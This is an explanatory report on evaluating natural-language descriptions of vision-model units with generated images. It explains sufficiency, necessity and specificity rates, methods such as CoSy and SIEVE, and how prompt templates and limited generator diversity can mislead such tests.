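# Sufficiency, Necessity and Specificity Tests of Vision Unit Explanations with Synthetic Stimuli

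## Units, text descriptions and generated test images

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image, layer by layer, into a usable output, such as the name of a class ("coffee mug") or a list of numbers that a language model can work with. Training, rather than a designer, determines what the layers in between compute. To find out what they compute, researchers often divide the network into small units and describe each in a few words, such as "dog" or "stripes". These descriptions may be wrong. Since about 2024, a popular way to check each one has been to give it to an image generator and see whether the resulting images activate the unit it is supposed to describe.

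### Units and activations

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define a unit as any function that gives a single number for an input. For a vision unit, the input is an image and the number is the unit's activation on that image. If "dog" describes the unit correctly, its activation should be high on pictures of dogs and low on other pictures.

The simplest unit is one neuron, or one channel of a convolutional network (a design that slides small filters across the image). A unit can also be a direction, which is a weighted sum of many neurons. Much recent work uses a third kind, the feature of a sparse autoencoder, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained on the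 first network's activations. Its encoder expands them into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature, and researchers hope that each has one meaning. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, trained such autoencoders, with 8,192 features each, on the image-processing parts of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two models that take both images and text.

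In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on whether autoencoder features are easier to interpret than neurons and call it inconclusive. In their own experiments, the standard measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another. Descriptions of autoencoder features therefore need checking as much as descriptions of neurons do.

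Most of these units first produce many values per image. A channel produces a grid of values, called a feature map, with one value for each location in the image. Newer models cut the image into patches and produce a value for each patch, which gives 4,096 values per feature in the Gemma 3 encoder. Pooling reduces these values to one, usually by taking their average or maximum. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) uses the average by default, while Chiaburu and colleagues take the maximum over patches.

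The choice between average and maximum pooling can change which images count as the strongest. Suppose a feature map has 49 cells. In one image a single cell has the value 49 and the others are zero, so the average is 1 and the maximum is 49. In another image every cell has the value 2, so the average and maximum are both 2. Average pooling ranks the second image higher, while maximum pooling ranks the first higher. A unit that responds to something small, such as a dog's nose, can look quite different under the two rules. Using one rule to test a description that was obtained with the other is in effect testing a different unit.

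### Where descriptions come from

The standard recipe starts with a large collection of natural photographs. Researchers run all of them through the model, sort them by the unit's activation, keep the few at the top and name what those have in common. They used to do the naming by eye. With thousands of units per model that stopped being practical, and three automated methods from 2022 and 2023 became the usual points of comparison:

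- MILAN, from Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, takes the 15 images that activate a unit most and marks the regions where it was active. The team asked people what such regions shared, for about 20,000 units, and trained a captioning model on the answers.
- CLIP-Dissect, from Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, relies on CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. It searches a list of 20,000 common English words for the one that best fits the images with the highest activations.
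- INVERT, from Bykov and colleagues (2023), needs photographs that already have labels. It picks the label, or a logical combination such as "dog OR llama", that best separates the images with high activations from those with low ones.

Only INVERT scores its candidates against the whole collection. The other two methods, like most of their successors, work from the top-ranked images. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, used one model to caption the top images and a language model to condense the captions into five candidate descriptions. In the current version of this method, which Ferrando and colleagues use as their baseline, a vision-language model writes the description directly from the top five images.

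A description written from a unit's top images is a guess, however good the writer, because a handful of pictures always has more than one thing in common. Photographs of dogs, for example, tend to contain fur, lawns and collars as well. Hernandez and colleagues describe a neuron, in a network trained to recognise scenes, that is active on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without animals nearby. Someone who looked only at its top images could write "grass" or "animals" with equal confidence, and either description would be wrong.

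Oikarinen and Weng list some mistakes that their method, CLIP-Dissect, made in the first layer of an image classifier. CLIP-Dissect described one neuron as "zebra" when the neuron probably just responds to stripes, and another as "underwater" when it probably responds to the colour blue. Human annotators made the second mistake too. The method also missed that a third neuron was active on white backgrounds.

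More capable models still have this problem. Ferrando and colleagues compared descriptions written from top images with descriptions obtained by steering, in which they gave the model a blank white image, artificially added the feature to its internal activations, and asked the language model what the picture showed. They then examined the 300 features where the two descriptions differed most in how well they matched the active regions. For 125 of the 300 features in InternVL3 (41.7%), steering produced a description of a background, while the top images produced a description of an animal. The researchers call this contextual bias. Because they selected the features for disagreement, the percentage is not an estimate for features in general, and steering can also produce wrong descriptions. The 125 cases arose when the describing model received whole photographs overlaid with a heat map.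 When they hid everything outside the active patches, the count fell to 19, which supports their interpretation and suggests that the surroundings had misled the model.

A second weakness, which better naming would not fix, is that the top images are a tiny part of what a unit responds to. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from further down the ranking, their descriptions tended to fit the top 0.1% well, but images from the top 1% and top 5% often showed different things. This is partly because the validation set of ImageNet, the labelled collection behind much of this work, holds 50,000 photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. One class can therefore fill the top 0.1% (50 images) but not the top 1% (500 images). The unit may well be active on the other 450 too, but a description drawn from the first few images does not cover them. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron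 Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of studies in which human raters judge a description by the top images alone. Such studies cannot show whether the description fits weaker activations, or whether everything that matches the description activates the unit.

### Why researchers generate the test images

The natural remedy is to test the description on new images. This is easy for "dog", because ImageNet has many photographs labelled as dogs, but much harder for "patches of grass near animals". Methods that write free text can produce any phrase, and most phrases have no collection of labelled photographs. One could pay people to mark where the description applies in an existing collection. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues put the cost at around $600 for one unit and one description, with three raters per image, which is too expensive for thousands of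 features.

A text-to-image generator gets around the shortage by producing new images from a line of text. It is trained on a very large number of images with captions. Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models, such as the versions of Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the text at each step, until a picture remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same text, so a researcher can generate fifty different dogs from the word "dog", or fifty curly coats, without searching for or labelling photographs.

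Bai and colleagues give another reason for preferring new images. If a unit's top photographs all show dogs on grass, more photographs from the same collection will probably show dogs on grass too. New images can help distinguish a real response to dogs from an artifact of the collection. This is a valid reason, but a generator is also trained on photographs and may well produce similar compositions. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, concede that the generator's training data may still influence their test images.

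Even so, the method can distinguish between descriptions when the top images cannot. For one neuron near the end of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, Ji and colleagues drew two plausible descriptions from its most activating photographs, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". They then generated images from each phrase and measured how often the neuron responded strongly. The rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coats. This is a good reason to reject the beard description but a weaker reason to accept the coat description, because images of curly coats usually also show a dog, and the neuron may be responding to the dog's other features.

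### The bare experiment

Stripped of variations, the test has four steps.

1. Take the description, for instance "dog".
2. Give it to a generator and collect a set of images. These are the concept images. Bai and colleagues make ten per description; Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, the best-known version of the experiment, make fifty.
3. Choose a second set for comparison, the control images. Usually these are natural photographs of all sorts of things, taken from the validation data of the model under study.
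4. Run both sets through the model, pool the unit's response to one number per image, and compare the two groups of numbers.

Two scores are common for the last step. The first is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen concept image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control image. An AUC of 1 means that every concept image activates the unit more than every control image, and a description unrelated to the unit would score 0.5 on average. Ferrando and colleagues also use the AUC, comparing images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 with random ImageNet photographs.

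The AUC depends only on which image in each pair has the higher activation, so a small difference counts as much as a large one. The mean activation difference (MAD) measures the size of the difference by subtracting the average activation on the controls from the average on the concept images. Kopf and colleagues divide the result by the standard deviation of activations on the controls, which are ordinary photographs, so that units with very different activation ranges can be compared.

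A unit can do well on both scores with the description "dog" even if it doesn't respond specifically to dogs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, gives the example of an imaginary unit that responds to pets. Given pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it is active only on the dogs and the cat. Generated images of dogs would also activate it, so the description "dog" would score very well if there were few pets among the controls. The description "cat" would score just as well. A unit that responds to fur might also pass the test for "dog", and so might one that responds to lawns, if most of the generated images show dogs on lawns.

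## What sufficiency, necessity and specificity each claim

Someone who describes a unit as "dog" usually means that it is active on all dogs and only on dogs. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, spell out this "all and only" reading for neurons in language models. The "all" and "only" claims need different evidence. Fifty generated images of dogs can show whether a unit is active on dogs, but not whether it is also active on cats, so the hypothetical pets unit would pass the test for "dog".

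### Three claims and three rates

Sufficiency means that the unit is active for all images that show a dog. Necessity means that the unit is active only for images that show a dog. Specificity means that the unit is inactive for images that don't show a dog.

Few units satisfy any of these claims without exception, so researchers measure each one as a rate. Sufficiency becomes P(active | concept), the share of images with the concept that activate the unit. Necessity becomes P(concept | active), the share of activating images that show the concept. Specificity becomes P(inactive | no concept), the share of images without the concept that leave the unit inactive.

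Take a collection of 10,000 images, of which 100 show dogs, another 100 show cats and 9,800 show neither. A unit is active on 90 of the dogs, 90 of the cats and 98 of the other images, or 278 images in all. For the description "dog", the rates are:

| Claim | Images to start from | What to count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 100 images with dogs | 90 activate the unit | 0.90 |
| Necessity | 278 images that activate the unit | 90 show dogs | 0.32 |
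| Specificity | 9,900 images without dogs | 9,712 leave the unit inactive | 0.98 |

"Dog" scores high on sufficiency and specificity, but two thirds of the images that activate the unit contain no dog. "Dog or cat" is a better description, with a necessity of 0.65 (180 of 278) and a specificity of 0.99. "Dog", "cat" and "dog or cat" all have a sufficiency of 0.90, so sufficiency alone gives no reason to prefer one of them.

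The specificity of 0.98 also depends on which images without dogs are counted. Only 100 of the 9,900 are cats, so the unit's response to cats hardly affects the result. Measured on cats alone, the specificity of "dog" is 0.10, because the unit is inactive on just 10 of them. Both figures are correct, but they are hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports which images served as controls.

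In language models, a neuron's description can do well on an automatic test and still have poor sufficiency and necessity. Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, using descriptions written by GPT-4 that had done well on an earlier test of this kind. To test sufficiency, they had a language model write sentences containing words and phrases that fit each description. To test necessity, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had the language model judge whether these fit the description. On average, sufficiency was 0.64 and necessity was 0.50. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another.

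Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether a feature can respond to a recognisable kind of text and still miss much of it. They took 1,347 features of a language model that had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability. For each feature, another language model wrote ten new texts similar to those that activated it, without seeing a description of the feature. Of these features, 82 were active on at most half of their new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor test texts don't seem to explain the failures, because human raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real activating texts, and gave the same rating to 83% of the real ones.

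### Why necessity and specificity differ

"The unit is active only if there is a dog" and "if there is no dog, the unit is inactive" are logically equivalent. Only an image that activates the unit without showing a dog can disprove either statement. It may therefore seem odd that the necessity of "dog" is 0.32 and its specificity is 0.98.

The two sentences are equivalent by contraposition, the rule that "if A, then B" is true exactly when "if not B, then not A" is true. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, point out that this rule does not hold for probabilities. In the example, the same 188 images (90 cats and 98 others) count against both necessity and specificity, but necessity compares them with the 278 activating images, while specificity compares them with all 9,900 images without dogs. Both rates would be 1 if there were no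 exceptions, but otherwise they can differ greatly.

How far apart depends on how rare the concept is. Write *p* for the share of images that show the concept, *s* for sufficiency and *f* for the share of images without the concept that activate the unit (1 minus specificity). Then

necessity = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

In the example, *s* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.019. With dogs in 1% of the images, necessity is 0.32. If *s* and *f* stayed the same, necessity would be 0.98 with dogs in half the images and below 0.05 with dogs in one image in 1,000.

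This matters for tests with generated images, because the researcher decides how many images of each kind to include. Suppose the test uses 50 images of dogs and 50 random images without dogs. About 45 of the dog images and one of the others will activate the unit, so 98% of the activating images will show dogs. That figure depends on the equal group sizes, so it doesn't estimate how many of the ordinary photographs that activate the unit show dogs.

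Sufficiency also has a counterpart, "if the unit is inactive, there is no dog". Its rate in the example is 0.999, since only 10 of the 9,722 images that leave the unit inactive show dogs. This is less impressive than it looks because 99% of all the images have no dog.

The choice of starting images also affects how quickly a test finds exceptions. Klayman and Ha (1987) worked this out in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, a psychology paper on people's habit of testing cases they expect to fit. In the example, a randomly chosen image without a dog activates the unit about once in 53 tries, while a randomly chosen activating image lacks a dog about twice in three tries. Starting from activating images therefore finds exceptions about 36 times faster. This factor is the number of images without dogs divided by the number of activating images, so it grows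 as the unit becomes more selective.

For rare concepts, it is efficient to test necessity by starting from images that activate the unit. A generator cannot easily provide these images because it needs a prompt, and nobody yet knows what to prompt for. Researchers have to search an image collection instead, and they can find only the exceptions it contains.

### Five ways a description can relate to a unit

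Klayman and Ha treat a hypothesis and the truth as two sets and ask how they can overlap. For a unit, one set holds the images that fit the description and the other holds the images that activate the unit. The table shows the five possible relations for a unit that is active on every dog and cat and nothing else.

| Relation of the description to the activating set | Example | Test on images that fit the description | Test on images that activate the unit |
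|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | "dog or cat" | No exceptions | No exceptions |
| Narrower | "dog" | No exceptions | Cats do not fit |
| Broader | "animal" | Bears leave the unit inactive | No exceptions |
| Overlapping | "black animal" | Black bears leave the unit inactive | White cats do not fit |
| Disjoint | "car" | Every image leaves the unit inactive | No image fits |

A test on images that do not fit the description can find the same mistakes as a test on activating images, but it takes longer when the unit is selective. For the description "dog", the non-fitting images would have to include some cats.

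Suppose a unit responds to more than just dogs, but not to all animals. Generating more images of dogs cannot show that "dog" is too narrow a description, because they will all activate the unit. A researcher who looks only at activating images also cannot discover that "animal" is too broad.

Klayman and Ha start from a case without noise, in which a single exception disproves the hypothesis but only checking every possible case can prove it. Real units are noisier. The unit in the 10,000-image example is inactive on 10 of the 100 dogs, so one dog that fails to activate it is not very surprising. The number of exceptions matters, and so does whether they have something in common. The 90 cats obviously do, while the other 98 images may be noise or may share something that nobody has named.

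Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most real descriptions that fail are either too narrow, which they call "too specific", or too broad, which they call "too generic". If a unit responds to several unrelated things, a description that names only one of them is too specific. If a unit responds only to flying birds, "bird" is too generic. "Too specific" does not mean that a description has a high specificity rate. In the pets case, the too-specific description "dog" has a lower specificity than the correct one.

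In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea of two sets more formally to sparse autoencoder features. They say that a unit detects a concept if it is active on essentially every example of it, which amounts to perfect sufficiency. One unit can detect several concepts, like the feature in their illustration that covers both tigers and cars. Separation also requires the unit to be inactive on everything else in the data, so that the two sets are equal. They measure the error as the share of the data that belongs to one set but not the other.

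That error can be low even for a poor description when units are selective. In the 10,000-image example, the error for "dog" is 198 images (10 missed dogs and 188 activating images without dogs), or about 2%. A description that fits no image would have an error of 278 images, which is still under 3%.

Zhang and colleagues also define approximation, which requires the sets to match on inputs outside the data too. A unit can separate dogs from everything else in a dataset and still be active on inputs unlike any in it. Generated images may be such inputs, so a rate measured on photographs may not hold for generated images, or vice versa.

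### The pets table, and two meanings of "precision"

Of the six animal pictures for the pets unit, only the two dogs and the cat activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues use this example to show the effect of descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. They score four descriptions by sufficiency, necessity and intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either or both. The table adds specificity, calculated from the same six images.

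| Description | Sufficiency | Necessity | Specificity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1 | no controls | 0.50 |

"Pet" has the same sufficiency as "dog" and "cat", and the same necessity as "animal". Only "pet" has an IoU of 1, because IoU falls when an explanation is either too narrow or too broad. Specificity can't be computed for "animal" because all six images show animals, so none can serve as a control.

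Oikarinen et al. and Huang et al. call sufficiency "precision" and necessity "recall", and Watson et al. draw the same parallel. If the description is treated as a prediction of the unit's activity, precision is the share of predicted activations that occur, and recall is the share of actual activations that the description predicts.

It is equally valid to treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two names. Precision is then the share of activating images that show the concept (necessity), and recall is the share of concept images that activate the unit (sufficiency). Oikarinen and colleagues note that Zhou and colleagues (2015) use "precision" in this second way. For the unit in the 10,000-image example, one paper could therefore report a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.32, and another could report the reverse. IoU and the F1 score, a common average of precision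 and recall, are the same either way.

Other terms can be just as confusing. Tian and colleagues use "sensitivity" for what this report calls sufficiency. Some researchers call a feature "specific" if the concept is usually present when the feature is active, which this report calls necessity. The only safe way to compare two papers is to check which images each one counts in the denominator.

### When something else in the picture activates the unit

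The sufficiency of "dog" can be just as high for a unit that, unlike the dog-and-cat unit, does not respond to dogs at all. If a unit responds only to grass, and 90 of the 100 dog photographs happen to show grass, the sufficiency of "dog" is again 0.90.

Some images show both a dog and grass, but others show a dog on a sofa or a lawn without a dog. A test can distinguish the descriptions "dog" and "grass" only if it includes images that show one without the other. If every dog in the test stands on a lawn and no control image shows a lawn, the two descriptions pick out the same images. All three rates are then the same for both, and adding more images of the same kind won't distinguish them.

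Fur is a harder case because nearly every dog has it. The dog-and-cat unit may be a fur unit, and the 98 other images may show bears and winter coats. Distinguishing a dog-and-cat unit from a fur unit requires unusual pictures, such as a hairless dog or a fur coat on a hanger.

Rates of this kind are correlational: they describe what occurs together in a set of images. The causal question is what would happen to the unit's activity if someone added a dog to an image or removed one. Watson and colleagues give the standard definitions, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to a unit, they read:

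- Causal sufficiency: given an image with no dog and an inactive unit, the probability that adding a dog would activate the unit.
- Causal necessity: given an image with a dog and an active unit, the probability that removing the dog would make the unit inactive.

For the grass unit, both probabilities are close to zero as long as the lawn stays the same. The causal test therefore reveals a mistake that we would miss if we looked only at the 0.90.

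Causal necessity does not, however, replace necessity as a rate. Suppose a photograph of a single dog activates the dog-and-cat unit. Erasing the dog will probably make the unit inactive, which would mean the dog was necessary for the activation in that photograph. Repeating this on all 90 such photographs may give a causal necessity near 1, even though only 32% of the activating images show dogs. Because every edit starts from a picture of a dog, the test cannot reveal that cats also activate the unit.

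It is also not obvious what else should change when the dog is removed. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) discusses making a face look older. If the edit ignores how age affects other features, the hair may not turn grey. Likewise, removing a dog should remove its fur but leave the lawn, so this edit can separate "dog" from "grass" but not from "fur". *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) calls images with this kind of change concept-level counterfactuals. Making them often requires a model that already represents the concepts separately, or knowledge of how one concept affects another.

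Ji and colleagues describe their test with generated images as an intervention. It is one in the sense that the researcher chooses the prompt, which determines the image. But changing the prompt from "beach" to "dog" may also add a lawn and change the lighting and camera angle, so a high activation rate does not show whether the dog or one of these other changes activates the unit.

A further causal claim is about the unit's effect on the model's output. Huang and colleagues tested this separately by replacing a neuron's activation with its value from a different input. If a neuron represents years, for instance, giving it the value from a text about another year should change which year the model says comes next. They found little or no such effect, even for neurons whose descriptions had high GPT-4 scores. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues more generally that reliably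 detecting a concept and playing a single causal role in the model's computation are different criteria, and that a unit can meet one without the other. Sufficiency, necessity and specificity, in either the correlational or the causal reading, are all about what activates the unit, so none of them establishes that the model uses the unit to recognise dogs.

### When activation is a matter of degree

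All the rates so far treat a unit as either active or inactive, but a unit's output is a number. The rates therefore depend on the threshold chosen for calling the unit active.

Oikarinen and colleagues count a fixed fraction of images, those with the highest activations, as active. If the fraction is 5%, 500 of the 10,000 images count as active. Even a perfect dog unit, which ranks all 100 dog images above everything else, then has a necessity of only 0.20, because the other 400 active images contain no dogs. If the fraction is 0.1%, only ten images count as active, and the same unit has a sufficiency of only 0.10. A low rate may therefore result from the threshold, and comparing rates across units is risky if the same threshold suits some units better than others.

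Zero can be a more natural threshold for sparse autoencoder features, which are exactly zero on most inputs. But some autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features for each input and set the rest to zero. Zhang and colleagues explain that a feature in such an autoencoder can have a positive score and still be set to zero because others scored higher. This might happen to a dog feature in a crowded street scene, which would lower its sufficiency.

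Watson and colleagues accept that a threshold loses information but defend its use, since people often want to know why a result fell above or below one. For example, someone refused a loan cares more about why their credit score is below 700 than about its exact value. Units in the middle of a network rarely have such a meaningful threshold.

The claims can instead be comparative. Sufficiency then means that images with dogs activate the unit more than images without them. The AUC measures this, and for "dog" in the 10,000-image example it is 0.94 if activation counts only as on or off. Necessity means that the stronger the activation, the more likely the image is to show a dog. This may hold for the strongest activations and fail for weak ones, so a single number may not show where the description stops working. Specificity means that activation stays near the unit's resting level for images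 without dogs.

The activity of some units can also fall below its resting level. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) accounts for this in neurons of the macaque visual cortex. Its method derives one hypothesis from the images that excite a neuron most and another from those that suppress it most. It then generates new images from both and checks the predicted responses on a "digital twin", a computer model of the visual cortex. A description that covers only what excites such a neuron leaves out half of its behaviour, and a test that only sorts images into active and inactive would not detect the omission.

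## Testing sufficiency with images generated from the description

Bai and colleagues used generated images to choose among five candidate descriptions of each unit. They generated ten images from each candidate, ranked all 50 by how strongly they activated the unit, and favoured the description whose images ranked highest, with a bonus for images that resembled the photographs that activate it most. This is a weak test of any single description, because one candidate is always selected, even if all five candidates are poor. The ranking part of the score also counts only each candidate's five best images, so a description can be selected even if its other five images barely activate the unit.

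### CoSy step by step

CoSy, the procedure of Kopf and colleagues, scores each description on its own. It inserts the description into a prompt template, so "coffee mug" becomes "realistic photo of a close up of coffee mug". Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a freely available image generator, produces the 50 concept images from this prompt. The control photographs come from ImageNet for a network that recognises objects, or from Places365 for one that recognises scenes. Average pooling then reduces the unit's activations on each image to one number, which is used to compute the AUC and the mean activation difference.

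Generating the images is the slowest step. Kopf and colleagues needed about 12 minutes on three graphics cards to make 150 images, 50 for each of three descriptions. At that rate, 1,000 descriptions would take almost three days, which helps explain why some later methods use far fewer images per description.

### What the prompt template adds

Kopf and colleagues chose their template by experiment. They took 50 random ImageNet classes, generated 50 images per class with each of five templates, and compared these with real photographs of the same class. As a measure of similarity they used CLIP, which can turn any image into a list of numbers; the closer two lists are, the closer the score is to 1. They repeated this for 50 Places365 scenes, and also measured how similar the generated images were to one another. The results for SDXL were:

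| Template | Similarity to ImageNet photographs | Similarity to Places365 photographs | Similarity among generated images (ImageNet classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| "a painting of [concept]" | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| "photo of [concept]" | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| "realistic photo of [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

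The close-up template scored best for objects and the plain "photo of" template for scenes, so Kopf and colleagues used the first for object networks and the second for scene networks. But the margins are tiny. For objects, the two templates differ by 0.01, while scores have a standard deviation of about 0.08. On a second measure, the Euclidean distance between images, "photo of" was slightly better for objects too. The only clear result is that paintings are a bad choice. One drawback of the close-up template, shown in the last column, is that its images are more alike than those from any other template.

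The template's other words affect every concept image, whatever the concept. With the close-up template, each image is a realistic photograph in which something fills most of the frame, while the control photographs vary in distance and framing. A unit that responds to the blurred backgrounds common in close-ups would probably be more active on the generated coffee mugs than on most controls, but also on generated tennis balls or submarines. Both "coffee mug" and "tennis ball" would then get good scores because of template words that appear in neither description.

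This does not seem to affect units in general, because random descriptions had an average AUC close to 0.5 in CoSy's own check. The average can still hide individual units that respond to the template. Close-ups leave less room for lawns and sofas, which makes it easier to tell a dog unit from a grass unit, but a close-up of a kitchen or a beach may cut off most of the described scene.

Varying the template can reduce the problem. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) adds a camera angle and a type of lighting to each prompt and varies both from image to image, which makes a description less likely to score well because of one particular viewpoint. A language model proposes descriptions, and *LINE* scores each by the unit's average activation on five generated images, then feeds the scores back to the language model for another attempt. Every prompt still asks for a realistic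 photo, though, and the generator still adds details that the prompt doesn't mention.

### SIEVE and the activation rate

Ji and colleagues measure the sufficiency rate, P(active | concept), more directly than CoSy does, since neither of CoSy's scores is that rate. In their method, SIEVE, they call it the activation rate. They first run a large set of photographs through the network and find the activation that only 1% of them exceed. They then generate images from the description and count what share exceed the same threshold. If 49 of 50 images do, the activation rate is 0.98.

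This threshold is strict. An image that activates the unit more strongly than 98% of the photographs do counts as a failure, although it would score almost perfectly on AUC. Ordinary photographs exceed the threshold 1% of the time, so even the rate of 0.26 for "small round beards", the description that lost to "curly dense coat", is 26 times the baseline. The beard images probably share something with what activates the neuron, even if "small round beards" is a poor name for it.

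For the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, Ji and colleagues report a mean activation rate of 86.29% for SIEVE, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect and 51.46% for the method of Bai and colleagues. From these figures, they claim that SIEVE's descriptions activate the units about 1.5 times as often as those of the best earlier method.

The comparison may be unfair. Ji and colleagues calculate the mean rate over all descriptions, discard every description whose rate is below that mean, and recalculate the mean over the rest. This raises the mean whenever the rates differ. If four descriptions have rates of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, the mean is 0.7. Discarding the first two raises it to 0.95, although no unit's response to any image has changed.

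The 86.29% is evidently the mean after SIEVE discards low-scoring descriptions. In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues removed the components of SIEVE one at a time. The full method again scored 86.29%, but it scored 72.87% without the verification step, which does the discarding. They do not say whether they also discarded low-scoring descriptions from the other methods. If they did not, the fairer comparison is 72.87% against 57.91%, which reduces SIEVE's lead from 28 percentage points to 15 and the ratio from 1.5 to about 1.3.

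Even the lower figure may favour SIEVE, because it also excludes units with no clear preference, defined as those whose 99th-percentile activation is less than ten times their median. Without this selection, the full method's score fell to 77.90%. Discarding poor descriptions makes sense when the aim is a list of reliable ones, but the mean over the remaining descriptions does not show how often the method describes a unit well.

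### What a pass leaves open

A pass rules out many wrong descriptions, but not those that fit the same images. The unit may respond to something that usually appears with the concept. For example, Ji and colleagues found a neuron in ResNet-50 that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Generated images of cats nearly always show the eyes, so "cat" would very likely pass. The neuron may well not respond to a cat facing away, but few generated images would show one.

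The unit may also respond to a wider category, as the pets unit does when the description is "dog". Kopf and colleagues mention "a tennis ball" and "a round object" as a specific and a general description of the same neuron. A neuron that fits either description would respond to generated tennis balls, so those images can't show which description is right.

A third possibility comes from the generator. A short prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified, and generators tend to fill in the rest the same way. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of "a wedding cake", which may always come out tall, tiered and white. A unit that responds to tall white objects would then pass as a wedding-cake unit, even if it doesn't respond to a flat chocolate wedding cake.

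Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, measured how strong this tendency is in 12 generators. They chose 100 everyday concepts, generated 100 images from each of several prompts per concept, and had GPT-4o answer questions about the images, such as what shape a cookie was. In one case 98% of the cookies were round. Their diversity score is a normalised entropy, which is 0 if every image gets the same answer and 1 if all possible answers are equally common. SDXL averaged 0.46 when all the images came from a single prompt, as they do in CoSy. A yes-or-no question would get about that score if 90% of the images had the same answer. FLUX.1-dev, which is newer and larger than SDXL, scored only 0.32, so newer generators are not necessarily more diverse.

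Drawing more images from the same prompt does not solve this. Kopf and colleagues repeated their test for six ImageNet classes with ten random seeds, and the AUC hardly changed (its standard deviation was at most 0.004). The score is therefore reproducible, but it would also be reproducible if all ten sets contained only round cookies.

### Whether "animal" yields mostly dogs

An image generator that produces some subjects more often than others can hide that a description is too broad. Suppose a unit responds only to dogs, but its description is "animal". If 40 of the 50 images generated for "animal" show dogs, the measured sufficiency will be about 0.8. If each image showed a different species, it would be 0.02, and the mistake would be obvious.

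Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023), in *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*, offer the closest evidence, though they give no figure for "animal". They took broad words from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by category, and generated 32 images for each. An ImageNet classifier then identified which narrower kinds the images showed. Their coverage score is 0 if the images do not differ in kind and 1 at the theoretical maximum. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the best of five generators, averaged 0.26, with 0.17 for birds and 0.06 for lizards. Prompted for a Belgian sheepdog, it generated only one of the two varieties the classifier could recognise.

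These are older generators, but Kopf and colleagues found something similar with a newer one. They generated 50 images for "pug", 50 for "ladybug", and 50 for each broader term above them in WordNet, up to "entity". Measured by CLIP similarity, the images for broad terms were no more varied than those for narrow ones. If the generator had spread its images over everything a word covers, "entity" should have produced a much more varied set than "pug". The test started from only two words, and CLIP similarity is a crude measure of variety. Still, it seems likely that "animal" yields mostly a few kinds of animal rather than a fair sample. Whether dogs are the most common depends on the generator, and a researcher can find out by looking at the images.

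If the generated images mostly show dogs, the simplest remedy is to name specific animals in the prompts, such as "cat", "bear" and "flamingo", and report a rate for each. Another option is to lower the guidance, a setting that controls how closely the generator follows the prompt. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin found that lower guidance makes the images more varied but less faithful to the prompt.

### How to read a failure

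A low score may mean that the description is wrong or too broad, or that the generated images do not show what it names. Rassin and colleagues checked 1,000 of their images and found that 92 left out the requested object. Half of their prompts put the object in an odd place, such as a cookie in a volcano crater, so a plain template should omit the object less often. Even with such a template, a perfect unit may have a sufficiency below 1 because some of its concept images lack the concept.

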